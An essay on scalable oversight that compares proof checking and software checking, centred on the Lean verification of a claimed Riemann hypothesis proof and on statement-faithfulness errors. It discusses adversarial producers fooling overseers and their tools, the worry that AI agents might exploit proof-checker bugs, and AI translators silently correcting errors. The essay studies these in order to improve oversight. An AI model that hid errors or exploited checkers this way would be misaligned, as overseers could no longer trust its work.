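# Checking proofs and checking software: why they differ and what that means for overseeing AI

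## What an overseer has to settle before accepting an answer

Scalable oversight is the search for methods that let an overseer, either a person or a weaker AI system, reliably judge the work of an AI system that is better at the task. The capability gap is how much better that system is at the task than the overseer. The overseer must accept or reject each output, such as a proof or a program. Proofs and programs can both be written in exact symbols that a computer can process. But people can accept some proofs with near certainty without understanding them, while programs that pass every test often turn out to be wrong.

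In *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, AI alignment researcher Jan Leike expects people to struggle to reliably evaluate a code base written entirely by a language model, because it may contain many subtle bugs and people already miss many bugs in ordinary code.

Before judging an answer, the overseer needs a specification, which is a statement, formal or in ordinary language, of what a correct output must do or satisfy. For a program that sorts names, "return the same names in alphabetical order" would be enough. Without the words "the same names", a program that always returned an empty list would qualify. The tester also needs a way to tell whether the program's behaviour is correct when it runs, which testers call an oracle. For sorting, the oracle can be a few lines of code that compare each name with the next and confirm that no name has been lost or added, but many programs have no oracle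 that simple.

A certificate is evidence that comes with an answer and lets a simple procedure confirm it. A filled-in sudoku grid is its own certificate, because anyone can check its rows, columns and boxes. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, Jason Wei uses sudoku as an example of a task that is much easier to verify than to solve.

A check can make two kinds of error. The false acceptance rate is the share of wrong outputs that a check passes. If 20 of 100 wrong sorting programs pass a set of tests, the rate is 20%. The false rejection rate is the share of correct outputs that a check fails. If five of 100 correct sorting programs fail, perhaps because the tests enforce a rule about capital letters that nobody asked for, the rate is 5%.

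### Answers that come with evidence

Factoring shows how well a certificate can work. Cryptographers set RSA-896, a 270-digit product of two large primes, as a public challenge. On September 19, 2026, Stephen Weis factored it with Anthropic's AI model Claude, which adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs). The run took ten days and about 30 GPU-years of computing, according to *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026). *RSA-896* (Weis, 2026) gives the full result, a pair of 135-digit numbers.

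An overseer can confirm the answer by multiplying the two factors. A reader can start with a pencil. The factors end in 919 and 489, the product of those endings is 449,391, and RSA-896 also ends in 391. Many wrong pairs would pass this partial check, including 919 and 489 themselves. Only a correct pair passes the full multiplication, which a computer does in a split second. This check works however large the capability gap is, because the person checking doesn't need to judge Claude's reliability or know how the factoring software works.

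How easy an answer is to check can depend on what comes with it. Suppose someone multiplies two 1000-digit primes and gives an overseer only the product, claiming that it has exactly two prime factors. The product was easy to produce, but *Asymmetric generation / verification costs* (2024) describes finding its factors to confirm the claim as practically impossible. If the producer also sends the two primes, the overseer can check the claim easily.

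A complete formal proof contains everything needed to verify its theorem. Each line follows from earlier lines by a stated rule, so a proof assistant (software such as Lean) can check the proof line by line. Even a short proof can cover infinitely many cases, as Euclid's one-paragraph proof that there are infinitely many primes does.

A program usually arrives without an argument that its instructions are right, even though whoever submits it is implicitly claiming that it will behave correctly on every input it may meet. Testing every input is rarely possible. A routine that adds two 64-bit whole numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, about 3.4 × 10^38, and running them all at a billion tests a second would take about 10^22 years. Real test suites cover a tiny fraction of the possible inputs, so the claim about the rest depends on the overseer's reasons for thinking that the tested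 inputs show how the program behaves on the others.

This is why some familiar examples of easy checking are questionable. Wei lists a website like Instagram among things that take a team years to write but that people can verify quickly. A quick look can show whether photographs load, but it can't show that strangers are unable to read private messages, because that requires ruling out every possible request that might expose them, including oddly formed ones.

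### Halting and Rice's theorem

Computability theory, the study of what algorithms can and cannot do, has a sharper version of the same contrast. Writing a program that halts, meaning that it eventually stops, is trivial, since it can print one word and then stop. But no algorithm can correctly determine, for every program, whether that program halts.

The argument goes back to Alan Turing. Suppose a procedure H could determine whether any program halts on a given input. A programmer could then write a program D that takes the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program halts when its input is its own text. D loops forever if H outputs "halts" and stops if H outputs "loops". When D runs on its own text, it therefore does the opposite of what H outputs. H is wrong either way, so no such H exists.

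Henry Gordon Rice generalised this in his 1951 doctoral dissertation. Rice's theorem is that no algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it has a given property of behaviour, if some programs have that property and others lack it. A property of behaviour concerns what a program does when it runs, such as "returns the square of its input". The theorem does not cover properties of a program's text, such as "contains a loop instruction", which a simple search can settle. A tool that could infallibly recognise squaring programs could also decide halting. To learn whether program A halts on input i, you would give the tool a new program that runs A on i, ignores the result, and then squares its own input. The new program is a squaring program exactly when A halts on i. The same argument works for "meets its specification".

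The same argument applies to safety, because a program that runs A and then does something unsafe will do the unsafe thing exactly when A halts. Alfonseca and colleagues concluded from this that nobody could ever ensure that a superintelligent AI system is safe. *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021), from CSER, a research centre on existential risk in Cambridge, rejected the inference. Rice's theorem rules out a single procedure for checking arbitrary programs, but engineers study particular ones. For example, a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and finishes is entirely predictable. Likewise, Pythagoras's theorem has a proof even though no single procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement.

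That seems right, but CSER also claimed that it takes deliberate effort to write a program whose outcome is unpredictable in principle. Hard cases can be very small, and people do find them by accident. In June 2024 researchers working on the busy beaver problem, which is to find how long a machine of a given size can run before it halts, discovered Antihydra. It is a Turing machine (a bare-bones mathematical model of a computer) with six states and two symbols, and its entire program is a table of twelve entries. BusyBeaverWiki's *BB(6)* explains that solving the six-state case now requires solving a "Collatz-like" problem. Such problems, which concern what happens when someone applies a simple arithmetical rule to a number over and over, are notoriously hard.

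Proving that a program halts can be hard even when it does. In principle, running it to the end is enough. But the six-state machine that currently holds the record, which a contributor called mxdys found in June 2025, runs for more steps than a power tower of tens whose height is a second power tower of tens, whose height is in turn a tower of eight tens. Nobody will be able to run it to the end, so the evidence that it halts has to be a mathematical argument.

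### Sending the answer back

In "Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General", the alignment researcher John Wentworth argues that people who believe checking is easier than producing have often picked up the intuition from problems in the class NP. Those are, roughly, the problems for which a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, so the intuition supports only the narrower claim that checking is easier than producing when checking is easy. His counterexample to the general claim is the halting problem. Anyone can write a program that halts, but no algorithm can verify for every program whether it halts.

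A commenter accepted the mathematics but denied that it matters much for delegating work. If an overseer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall, the producer might deliver one of 6.0000001 inches. Judging that pile would take precision instruments and a philosophical account of what "tall" means, but the overseer can ask for a taller pile instead. Similarly, someone who asks for a program that halts and gets one that searches for a contradiction in arithmetic can tell the producer to try again.

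theHigherGeometer (2026) relayed a report that on November 16, 2026 a ChatGPT user found one such program, a 192-state Turing machine that halts if and only if New Foundations, an axiom system for set theory, is inconsistent. An overseer who accepted this machine as "a program that halts" would also be accepting that New Foundations is inconsistent. The overseer can easily send it back and ask for the one-word program instead.

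Wentworth answered that this policy looks much weaker against an adversary. A producer trying to get bad work accepted will avoid submitting anything that looks borderline and will look for a case that fools both the overseer and the overseer's tools. He also doubted the everyday examples in the reply, such as the observation that reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one. Reviewing is easier only because nobody expects reviewers to catch everything, he argued, and he suggested that almost no one would feel competent to review if one missed error meant a death sentence. The response was that delegation needs only a meaningful chance of catching bad work, and that a person who has overlooked a trick in some code can usually see it once somebody points it out. Another commenter objected that confirming individual bugs is easy but never shows that none remain, which is what the overseer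 wants to know.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. The reply shows that an overseer does not need a method for judging every possible output, so the halting problem is a poor guide to practice on this point. It does not show that the outputs an overseer feels sure about are correct. As a commenter on Wentworth's 2024 follow-up, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano*, pointed out, outputs that leave the reviewer unsure carry little risk, because the reviewer can reject them or ask for an explanation. The risky outputs are those where the reviewer feels sure but has overlooked something. The commenter thought these are rare with a good reviewer, but that is an empirical guess and could prove wrong as the capability gap grows.

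In the follow-up, Wentworth attributed most of his disagreement with Paul Christiano to their different views on how easy verification is. By Wentworth's account, Christiano expects people to hand a lot of alignment research to AI. Wentworth wrote that most of the goods in his house would, on close study, turn out to be bad in ways he had never noticed, and he expects the same of outsourced alignment research. A commenter objected that a buyer with little time does well to get something good enough, even if a long investigation would find improvements.

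Two of Wentworth's other examples come closer to the overseer's position. In one, a contractor returns a large chunk of C code. Wentworth argued that stating formally what the code should do would be at least as much work as writing it. In the other, an AI system gives him a mathematical proof that a particular refrigerator is the best for him by his own long-term values. He could not use the proof, because he does not understand those values well enough to tell whether it starts from the right assumptions about them. The problem in the refrigerator example is specification. A proof can confirm only what someone has stated, so even a flawless proof does not help an overseer who has stated the wrong thing.

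### How many accepted answers are wrong

Most work has no perfect check, so the overseer has to use one that sometimes errs. How far to trust an accepted answer then depends on how often the check accepts wrong answers, how often it rejects right ones, and how often the producer is right to begin with.

Take a check that passes 20% of wrong outputs and 95% of right ones, and give it 1,000 submissions of which 90% are right. Of the 900 right ones it passes 855, and of the 100 wrong ones it passes 20. The overseer accepts 875 answers, and 20 of them, or 2.3%, are wrong. Now let only half the submissions be right. The same check passes 475 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so 17% of what the overseer accepts is wrong. The check has not changed at all. In general, if p is the share of submissions that are right, a the false acceptance rate and r the false rejection rate, then

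share of accepted answers that are wrong = (1 − p)a / [(1 − p)a + p(1 − r)].

An overseer who moves the same producer from routine tasks to harder ones should therefore expect a larger share of the accepted work to be wrong, even if the check is as good as before at telling right answers from wrong ones. When only one submission in ten is right, this check accepts 180 wrong answers and 95 right ones.

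The formula can also be used to weigh the effects of sending unclear work back. Suppose that half of 1,000 submissions are right, and that a stricter overseer, who accepts only what is plainly correct, passes 2% of the wrong ones and 50% of the right ones. That overseer accepts 10 wrong answers and 250 right ones, so the share of accepted answers that are wrong falls from 17% to 3.8%. But 250 correct answers go back to the producer along with 490 wrong ones. Whether the stricter standard is worthwhile depends on how much effort the rework takes and how much damage a wrong answer does. Checking the factors of RSA-896 by multiplying them involves no such tradeoff, because a, the share of wrong answers that pass, is zero, so no accepted answer is wrong however unreliable the producer is.

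## Checking a proof by machine

Proof assistants can check a theorem about as reliably as multiplication checks a factorization, even when nobody has read the whole proof. On November 20, 2026, the number theorist Levent Alpöge, who works at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. It consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis in 17 Million Lines* (Maier, 2026) reports that Alpöge acknowledged he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument. About a day later, the Lean community and the community behind Mathlib, Lean's main library of mathematics, certified the proof as correct.

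### What the kernel does

Here is a complete Lean theorem with its proof.

```
theorem swap (P Q : Prop) (h : P ∧ Q) : Q ∧ P :=
  And.intro h.right h.left
```

Everything before `:=` is the statement. It takes any two propositions P and Q and any proof h of "P and Q", and its conclusion is "Q and P". The second line is the proof. `h.right` is the part of h that proves Q, and `h.left` is the part that proves P. `And.intro` combines proofs of two propositions into a proof of both, in the order given.

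Every proof in Lean must pass a check by the kernel, a small program inside Lean. For this proof, the kernel works out what each piece proves. The first piece proves Q and the second proves P, so the rule applied to them gives a proof of "Q and P". The kernel compares that with the statement and finds a match. If `h.left` came first, the line would prove "P and Q", and Lean would reject it. The check doesn't depend on what P and Q are about, or on why anyone would want to swap them.

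Authors rarely write proofs in this much detail. They usually give Lean short commands, called tactics, which a much larger body of software expands into a full proof. That software can be complicated and even buggy without doing much harm, because the kernel checks the proofs it produces.

Once the kernel has accepted `swap`, later proofs can use the theorem by name, and the kernel uses only its statement without rechecking its proof. A very long proof therefore breaks up into many small checks, each involving only a few statements. The Riemann proof has 1,484,729 declarations (definitions and theorems), including the auxiliary ones that Lean generates automatically.

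A human referee who made a mistake on only one declaration in a million would still have about a 77% chance of making at least one mistake over the whole Riemann proof. A correct kernel makes no mistakes, however many declarations it checks. If the kernel has a fault, it goes wrong only where a proof uses the faulty part.

It also makes no difference who or what wrote the proof. Langley (2026), in *We have proof automation now*, stated the principle that once the statement is correct, only the existence of a proof matters, not its contents. He qualified this by noting that people who prove things about software do care how their proofs are organised, because they have to keep adjusting them as the code changes. He also noted that a sufficiently complicated proof can make a checker use vast amounts of memory.

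### What the overseer still has to trust

Proofs in Lean start from axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Most mathematics in Lean needs at most three. The first makes two propositions equal if they imply each other. The second lets a proof pick an element from any nonempty collection, even without a rule for picking it. The third lets mathematicians treat related objects as the same, as they do with 1/2 and 2/4.

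Lean has a command that lists the axioms a theorem depends on. This helps find unfinished proofs. Lean lets an author fill a gap in a proof with the placeholder `sorry`, and any theorem that depends on that gap has an extra axiom in its list. The list can also change for harmless reasons. *The Footprint Moved*, on the website Artificial Wasteland, describes a one-line theorem that uses two axioms under one release of Lean and three under the next. The newer release uses a different proof of a supporting fact, but the theorem still means the same thing.

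The overseer also has to trust the kernel's code, the compiler that built it, and the computer it runs on. Repeating the check with different checkers on different machines makes an accidental fault in any one of these much less of a concern, but it doesn't help if the statement being proved is wrong.

### Buzzard's four questions

Eight days before Alpöge's announcement, Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician at Imperial College London, published *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) on the Xena blog. The post explains how to interpret a claim that Lean has checked a theorem, especially when AI wrote the code. OpenAI had released 722 mathematics papers the month before, around 45% of them with some Lean code. Some readers took the code as a guarantee. Others thought it meant little, because Lean had recently had a serious bug and AI systems sometimes cheat.

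Buzzard thought that the code provides real evidence, but only after someone has checked that the formal statement matches the informal one, that the code compiles, that it proves the formal statement, and that the proof is valid rather than exploiting a bug in the kernel. He stressed that for many of the OpenAI papers nobody had yet run all four checks, though he had no reason to expect failures. About 38 of 290 results with Lean code failed the first check because the code did not state the paper's main theorem, though OpenAI had never claimed that it did.

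The Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), answered the same four questions for Alpöge's proof.

The Riemann hypothesis concerns the zeta function, which encodes how the prime numbers are distributed. In Mathlib's version, every complex number s at which the zeta function is zero must have real part 1/2, apart from −2, −4, −6 and so on, where the zeros are well understood. This version also excludes s = 1, where the true zeta function has no value, because Lean requires every function to have a value everywhere and so has to supply one.

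The definition of the zeta function existed before the Riemann proof. Loeffler and Stoll (2025) described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean*, along with the related theory, which they had used to prove a classical theorem about primes in arithmetic progressions. A badly wrong definition would probably have caused problems in that earlier proof. By contrast, some famous theorems can't yet be stated with Mathlib's existing definitions. Stating them takes thousands of lines of new definitions, which somebody has to check.

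The overseer therefore had very little to read. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, as a treemap*, two files contain the whole claim. One defines four propositions that extend the hypothesis to a wider family, the Dirichlet L-functions. The other proves these four propositions and Mathlib's `RiemannHypothesis` by citing theorems from the remaining 175,185 files.

When Lean compiles a file, it carries out the author's commands and builds the full proof. Compiling can be a serious obstacle for an overseer with an ordinary computer. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic asked Buzzard to look at 13 million lines of Lean that proved Fermat's Last Theorem. He put the code in a sandbox, which isolates it from the rest of the machine, because AI-generated code could in theory delete his files. He quickly ran out of memory and told Anthropic that he could make no claims about the code until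 he saw it compile. The code compiled after Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

Compiling the Riemann proof took 21 hours on a powerful Amazon cloud machine, according to Jay (2026) in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*. Dozens of people had compiled it by the time of the certification, and all obtained the same exported proof. Maier reported that a build inside a sandbox also produced an identical export.

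**Comparing the statements.** A theorem can have the right name and wording even though something elsewhere in the code has changed what the words mean. Nobody is going to find that by reading 17 million lines. So someone other than the author writes a challenge file, which imports only Mathlib and states the theorem with `sorry` in place of a proof. A comparison tool then checks that the submitted code proves exactly that statement, using the same definitions.

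Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, ran this comparison. The file sizes in his *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) give an idea of how much work it saves. The exported challenge, which contains all five statements and everything they depend on from the library, is about 351 megabytes, and the exported proof is 61.6 gigabytes. The challenge, which determines what the statements mean, is therefore about 0.6% of the size of the whole, and Mathlib's experts had already reviewed nearly all of it. Two separate tools, Comparator and a mode of the checker con-leche, found that the five theorems matched the challenge.

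Lean source code can run programs while it compiles, so a malicious author might try to interfere with the check. An exported proof is only data, so it is safer to check. Sutherland gave the export to nanoda, a kernel Chris Bailey wrote independently in the programming language Rust. Nanoda accepted the proof in just under 28 minutes, while con-leche took 3 minutes and 15 seconds. According to Maier, Alpöge's timeline for finding the proof ran from October 6 to November 16.

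### What had finished by the time of the certification

Sutherland ran all the checks below, using Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. The communities published their certification on November 21 at 13:55 UTC.

| Check | What it did | State at certification |
|---|---|---|
| Compilation | Built all 175,187 files | Passed |
| Axiom list | Listed the axioms beneath the five theorems | Only the three standard axioms |
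| Library check | Compared 8,322 Mathlib files with the official copies | Identical, byte for byte |
| Statement comparison | Matched the five theorems against the challenge | Passed |
| Kernel replay | Put every compiled file through Lean's own kernel | Passed |
| Other kernels | Rechecked the proof with nanoda, con-leche and lean4lean | Accepted |
| Lean's kernel on the export | Rechecked the exported proof with the default kernel and a hardened version | Unfinished |
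| Full Comparator run | Combined the statement comparison with several kernels | Kernel stages unfinished |

Five files hit lean4lean's limit on the number of steps, but passed when Sutherland raised it. The versions of con-leche and con-ron that came with Lean gave no verdict because they did not support one kind of definition in the proof. A newer version of con-leche did support it. Maier listed con-ron among the checkers that had accepted the proof as of the morning of November 22.

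In their certification, the Lean and Mathlib communities listed Lean's official kernel among the checkers that had accepted the exported proof, but by Maier's account its run on the export still had no verdict the next morning. Perhaps they meant the replay, in which the same kernel had accepted all 175,187 compiled files. Other kernels had also accepted the export, so the omission was small, but Buzzard was still waiting for the full Comparator run.

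Michael Rubinstein at the University of Waterloo repeated the main checks on his university's servers. He reported on November 21 in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the compilation, the axiom list, the kernel replay and nanoda had all finished without errors.

How much this should raise an overseer's confidence depends on how often the check accepts a wrong proof. Claimed proofs of the Riemann hypothesis appear every year, and almost all are wrong. Suppose that one in a thousand is right. A referee who passes every right proof and 1% of wrong ones would accept about ten wrong proofs for each right one, so 91% of the accepted proofs would be wrong. If the check passes only one wrong proof in a million, that figure falls to 0.1%. Nobody has measured the false acceptance rate for this combination of checks, and one in a million is only an illustration.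 But Maier quotes Sutherland as telling *Scientific American* that the chance that "anything is fishy here is approximately zero", and it is hard to see how anyone could say that about a 17-million-line proof after only reading it.

### Bugs in the checkers

Most mistakes in machine-checked mathematics probably lie outside the kernel. After Buzzard's post, Artificial Wasteland used his questions to review the 26 Lean files behind its own pages. Six kernels accepted every file, but thirteen statements on the pages went beyond what the files proved. This evidence comes from one small website, but the pattern resembles what Buzzard found in the OpenAI papers.

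A kernel bug is rarer and potentially much worse. If a kernel accepts a proof of a contradiction, it can accept a proof of anything, since every statement follows from a contradiction.

This happened in July 2026, when Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about repeatedly halving a number if it is even, or tripling it and adding one if it is odd. The file had no gaps, and both Lean's kernel and nanoda accepted it. Three days later, Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of a contradiction and reported the bug. Lean's developers had a fix within an hour, as Lean's creator recounts in de Moura (2026), *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*.

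The two checkers had failed for different reasons. Lean's kernel omitted a check on certain complicated definitions. Nanoda made that check but omitted another, and the false proof happened to get past both checkers. Nanoda's developers had already fixed their bug, but Kumar had used a week-old copy. He thought the timing was a coincidence but could not rule out that the AI model had seen the nanoda bug report. A third checker, lean4lean, shared Lean's bug because its author had carried over that part of the code from Lean's kernel.

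Lawrence Paulson, who created the proof assistant Isabelle, wrote in Machine Logic's *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) that he knew of no case in which an independent checker had caught an error that a proof assistant's kernel had missed. In this case, too, the independent checker missed the error. Paulson acknowledged that people have found bugs of this kind in Isabelle and many other systems. De Moura replied, in effect, that independent checking still works, because the false proof needed two distinct bugs, but that users need current versions.

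Paulson seems right about the record and de Moura about the remedy. An up-to-date nanoda no longer had the flaw that the false proof relied on. Still, the episode is a warning against multiplying checkers' error rates, which works only if their errors are unrelated. In that case, if two checkers each pass one wrong proof in a thousand, both will pass only one in a million. Shared code breaks that assumption, as it did with lean4lean, and so does a producer who knows both programs and looks for a wrong proof that gets past both.

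*Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) describes a short spike of such bugs in Lean's kernel, other Lean checkers and other proof assistants after AI models became very good at finding them. People also began to worry that an AI agent might find it easier to exploit a bug than to write the proof it had been asked for. Breitner, who works on Lean, had not seen an agent do this unless explicitly asked to.

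Lean's developers encouraged people to write more checkers, and a public collection now has 36. They also wanted one with a proof of its own correctness. Breitner first tried a program that would justify every step in a simpler logical system. It handled a good part of Mathlib, but the extra bookkeeping made it too slow for practical use. His next attempt, con-leche, needs only one proof, that the checker itself is correct, and can then run at full speed.

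Claude wrote con-leche and the proof under Breitner's close supervision. The proof shows that everything con-leche accepts can be interpreted as true statements about sets. A contradiction has no such interpretation, so con-leche's algorithm can't accept one. The program was also fast and could check all of Mathlib in about 100 seconds. By the middle of October, five weeks before Alpöge's announcement, Lean came with four additional kernels, including con-leche (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*).

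The proof that a checker is correct assumes that set theory contains no contradiction, and the compiler that produced the running program could still have a bug. To guard against compiler bugs, Breitner used AI to translate con-leche into Rust, then used a verification tool to prove that the Rust version, con-ron, follows the same algorithm. A bug would now have to affect two unrelated compilers in the same way to go unnoticed. Lean's official kernel checked con-leche's proof, which looks circular, but other kernels can recheck it.

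These precautions mattered especially for the Riemann proof. The July bug could be reached only by code that bypasses Lean's usual front-end checks and sends definitions straight to the kernel. Maier notes that some of Alpöge's code also skips front-end checks, leaving the kernel as the only safeguard. Skipping them is legitimate, but it means that a successful check by one kernel would have been less reassuring than usual.

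Another possible weakness is that Claude was involved in so much of this work. It helped find the proof, it wrote con-leche, and both Sutherland and Rubinstein used it to run their checks. An overseer who suspected Claude could disregard all of that and still rely on the checks by nanoda and Lean's own kernel, which ran on machines that dozens of people controlled. Jay also reports that checkers written in C# and Java accepted the whole proof.

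### Correct, and still not understood

Maier wrote that on November 22 nobody, including Alpöge, could explain the whole proof. The code had almost no comments. Alpöge had said that a prose version was more than 250,000 pages long. He later called that figure a joke, and Landymore (2026) reported in *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* that the real length was 60,000 pages.

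Volunteers cut the code by about a fifth, and on November 25 Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a complete rewrite. Its readable edition has about 478,000 lines including comments, and a compact edition has about 76,000 lines of code. The rewrite proves the same five statements, so nobody had to check whether its argument matched the old one. Rubinstein ran the compact edition through the full Comparator check, and after five hours all six kernels had accepted it. The theorem has therefore passed the complete procedure, regardless of how the unfinished runs on the original code turned out.

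Shorter code is easier to study, but it still falls far short of explaining the proof. According to Dehaye (2026), in *News from the front lines of AI disruption*, the readable edition had barely shrunk by November 27, after more than 2,000 further changes. Paul-Olivier Dehaye, who had worked on the zeta function, still did not find the proof elegant. Rubinstein had meanwhile started a prose guide with the help of several AI models. Its second version, a 265-page draft, reduces the Riemann hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims but proves none of them outright. Mathematicians did get an argument they could read on the day of Alpöge's announcement, a 940-page draft by Alessandro Masullo, but readers using AI reported problems in it within hours, as Torres (2026) notes in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*.

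This matters only if the overseer wants to do more with the work than accept or reject the theorem. For example, the certified theorems cover the zeta function and Dirichlet L-functions, but mathematicians often use the name "generalized Riemann hypothesis" for much broader families. Whether the method extends to those families depends on how the argument works, which the overseer can't learn from the kernels' verdicts.

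## Checking that a formal statement says what was meant

A kernel can't check whether a formal statement is faithful, meaning that it matches the informal claim it stands for. Checking this took little work for the Riemann hypothesis, but other statements can contain small mistakes that are easy to make and hard to spot.

Mohammad and Sheikh (2026), in *The Faithfulness Gap*, illustrate this with the extreme value theorem. In ordinary language, the theorem is that every continuous function on a compact set attains its maximum. On the number line, the interval from 0 to 1 is compact if it includes both ends. A faithful Lean version assumes that the set K is compact and nonempty and that f is continuous on K. It then concludes:

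```
∃ x ∈ K, ∀ y ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

In words, K contains a point x where f is at least as large as it is at every point y of K. If the translator forgets to assume that K is nonempty, the statement is false, because the empty set is compact and contains no such x. If the translator swaps the two quantifiers ("there is" and "for every"), the conclusion becomes:

```
∀ y ∈ K, ∃ x ∈ K, f y ≤ f x
```

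Now x can be different for each y, so a proof can choose x = y. The statement is true of any function on any set and has nothing to do with maxima. Lean accepts all three versions as well formed, and the kernel will accept a proof of the swapped version just as it would a proof of the real theorem.

The English sentence doesn't mention that K is nonempty either, because mathematicians take it for granted. A word-for-word translation would produce the false version, so a translator has to know what the writer meant.

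### Ways to get a statement wrong

Dropping an assumption is a common mistake when formalizing a statement. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) examines five collections of Lean problems used to test AI provers. In one olympiad problem, the task is to prove that the segments joining 997 points in a plane have at least 1,991 different midpoints. An early Lean version didn't require the points to be distinct. If they all coincide, there is only one midpoint, so the Lean statement is false. An overseer can catch this by asking an AI prover to prove the negation of the statement. If it succeeds, either the translation or the original claim is wrong.

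A missing assumption can also be harmless. In a linear algebra exercise from another collection, the Lean version omits the condition that a vector space has finite dimension. The theorem doesn't need this condition, although Ammanamanchi and colleagues write that it does. The proof requires only that every subspace has a complement, which follows in any dimension from Lean's standard axiom of choice. The Lean version is therefore true and more general than the textbook's, so a proof of it also proves the exercise.

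Errors caused by number types are less visible. Lean's natural numbers start at 0, so subtraction stops there, and 2 − 3 is 0. One problem asks how the set M of numbers a² + 1 is related to the set N of numbers b² − 4b + 5, where a and b are positive whole numbers. M is 2, 5, 10, 17 and so on, and N contains all of these and also 1, so M lies strictly inside N. The translator used natural numbers throughout. The formula still looks right, but when b is 1, 2 or 3, Lean computes b² − 4b as 0, and the formula gives 5 instead of 2, 1 and 2. N then loses both 1 and 2 and lies strictly inside M, which reverses the answer.

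Some mistakes make the assumptions impossible to satisfy. Another olympiad problem concerns an infinite repeating word whose shortest period is N. The translator expressed "shortest" by assuming that the word has no period smaller than N. In Lean, the numbers smaller than N include 0, which counts as a period of every word because a shift of zero places changes nothing. No word satisfies the assumption, so the statement is trivially provable whatever its conclusion. A very short proof of a supposedly hard problem is therefore a warning sign. A prover can confirm that the assumptions are at fault by deriving a contradiction from them alone.

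A translator can also use the wrong definition. Mohammad and Sheikh describe a theorem about groups that became a theorem about monoids, which are like groups except that their elements need not have inverses. The theorem is that a structure-preserving map never sends two different elements to the same element if it sends only the identity to the identity. The change makes the theorem false. For example, the map that adds the two numbers in a pair of non-negative integers sends only (0, 0) to 0, but sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 1. Mohammad and Sheikh treat the change as a matter of convention that no proof could reveal, and their error detector passed it. Since even researchers who study mistranslation can misjudge which conditions matter, an overseer shouldn't rely on careful reading alone.

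Silent correction is a particular problem for an overseer checking whether reasoning is sound. *FaithformBench* (Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues, 2026) changed a 45 to 51 in a correct step of reasoning that assumed 3^x = 5, which made the step wrong. Kimina, an AI model trained to translate mathematics into Lean, made x a real number when it translated the correct version but a natural number when it translated the wrong one. No natural number satisfies 3^x = 5, so the assumption became impossible and the wrong step became provable.

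When a question has only one right answer, proving two different answers also exposes a bad translation. *Efficient Proof Generation for Lean Statements with Multiple Candidate Answers* (Lin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 12 candies shared among some children so that each gets four. The answer is three children, but the translator dropped the condition that each child gets four and required only a number that divides 12. Lean then accepted proofs for both 3 and 6.

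### How often translations fail

Ammanamanchi and colleagues ran automatic checkers over 13 published versions of their five collections, totaling 10,318 problems. The checkers raised 4,833 warnings, for example about divisions where nothing rules out a divisor of zero, since Lean evaluates 2/0 as 0. Only 398 of the warnings came with a machine-checked demonstration of a fault. About half of those appear to come from one collection that declared its statements as axioms, which would let a prover "prove" a statement by citing it.

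Many of the 13 versions are copies of one another, so these totals don't give an error rate. The full FormalMath collection alone has 141 proven faults among 5,560 problems. One problem can have several faults, so at most 2.5% of the problems have a proven fault. But this counts only faults that simple checkers can prove. They would not detect, for instance, that a Lean version leaves out the part of an olympiad problem that asks when two quantities are equal.

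Finding faults of that kind takes a reader who understands both versions. On 92 problems with known labels, GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its warnings were correct. Its warnings could still help an overseer decide what to read first. Faulty statements can also lead an overseer to reject a capable producer. Two AI provers solved none of 20 problems with proven faults. With the statements corrected, one solved three and the other two.

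Mistranslation seems to be much more common when the original reasoning is wrong. *LeanSide* (Guo, Kothari and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that translates students' linear algebra proofs into Lean, checks each step and reports back in English. Experts reviewed every step from 23 study sessions and found the translation unfaithful for 18 of 1,038 correct steps (1.7%) and 22 of 117 incorrect steps (18.8%).

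A common cause was a small slip by the student, such as leaving out a transpose and so multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes. Lean rejected the resulting statement as badly formed. The translator kept revising its output until Lean accepted it, so it corrected the slip despite instructions to preserve mistakes. Among the faithfully translated steps, the system passed only one incorrect step, which it had wrongly treated as a known fact and never checked. Almost all the risk of accepting a wrong step therefore came from the translation.

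LeanSide also has a check that people can use without knowing Lean. One component translates each Lean statement back into English without access to the student's proof, so it can't copy what the student wrote. When students judged whether the system had interpreted their own proofs correctly, they agreed with the experts on 83% of the unfaithful steps and 87% of the faithful ones. Judging a translation of someone else's proof is probably harder.

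Cornish and colleagues tested silent correction on a larger scale. They took 12,784 steps from solutions that human experts had marked as error-free, and used an AI model to make a slightly altered, incorrect copy of each. AI judges found that about 98% of the copies were incorrect. Eight translators turned both versions into Lean, and a prover tried to prove or refute the translations. If it proved the translation of an incorrect step, the translator had almost certainly changed the meaning. This method can miss unfaithful translations, because the prover sometimes fails and a translation can be both unfaithful and false.

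All four specialised translators often corrected mistakes silently. Goedel was the best of them at translating correct steps, but it also did this most often on the three harder sets of problems. Cornish and colleagues think this is probably a side effect of training models to produce statements with correct proofs. Four general-purpose models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT 5.2, silently corrected mistakes much less often, though newer models have since replaced them. An overseer who chose a translator only by its results on correct mathematics could easily choose one that hides errors.

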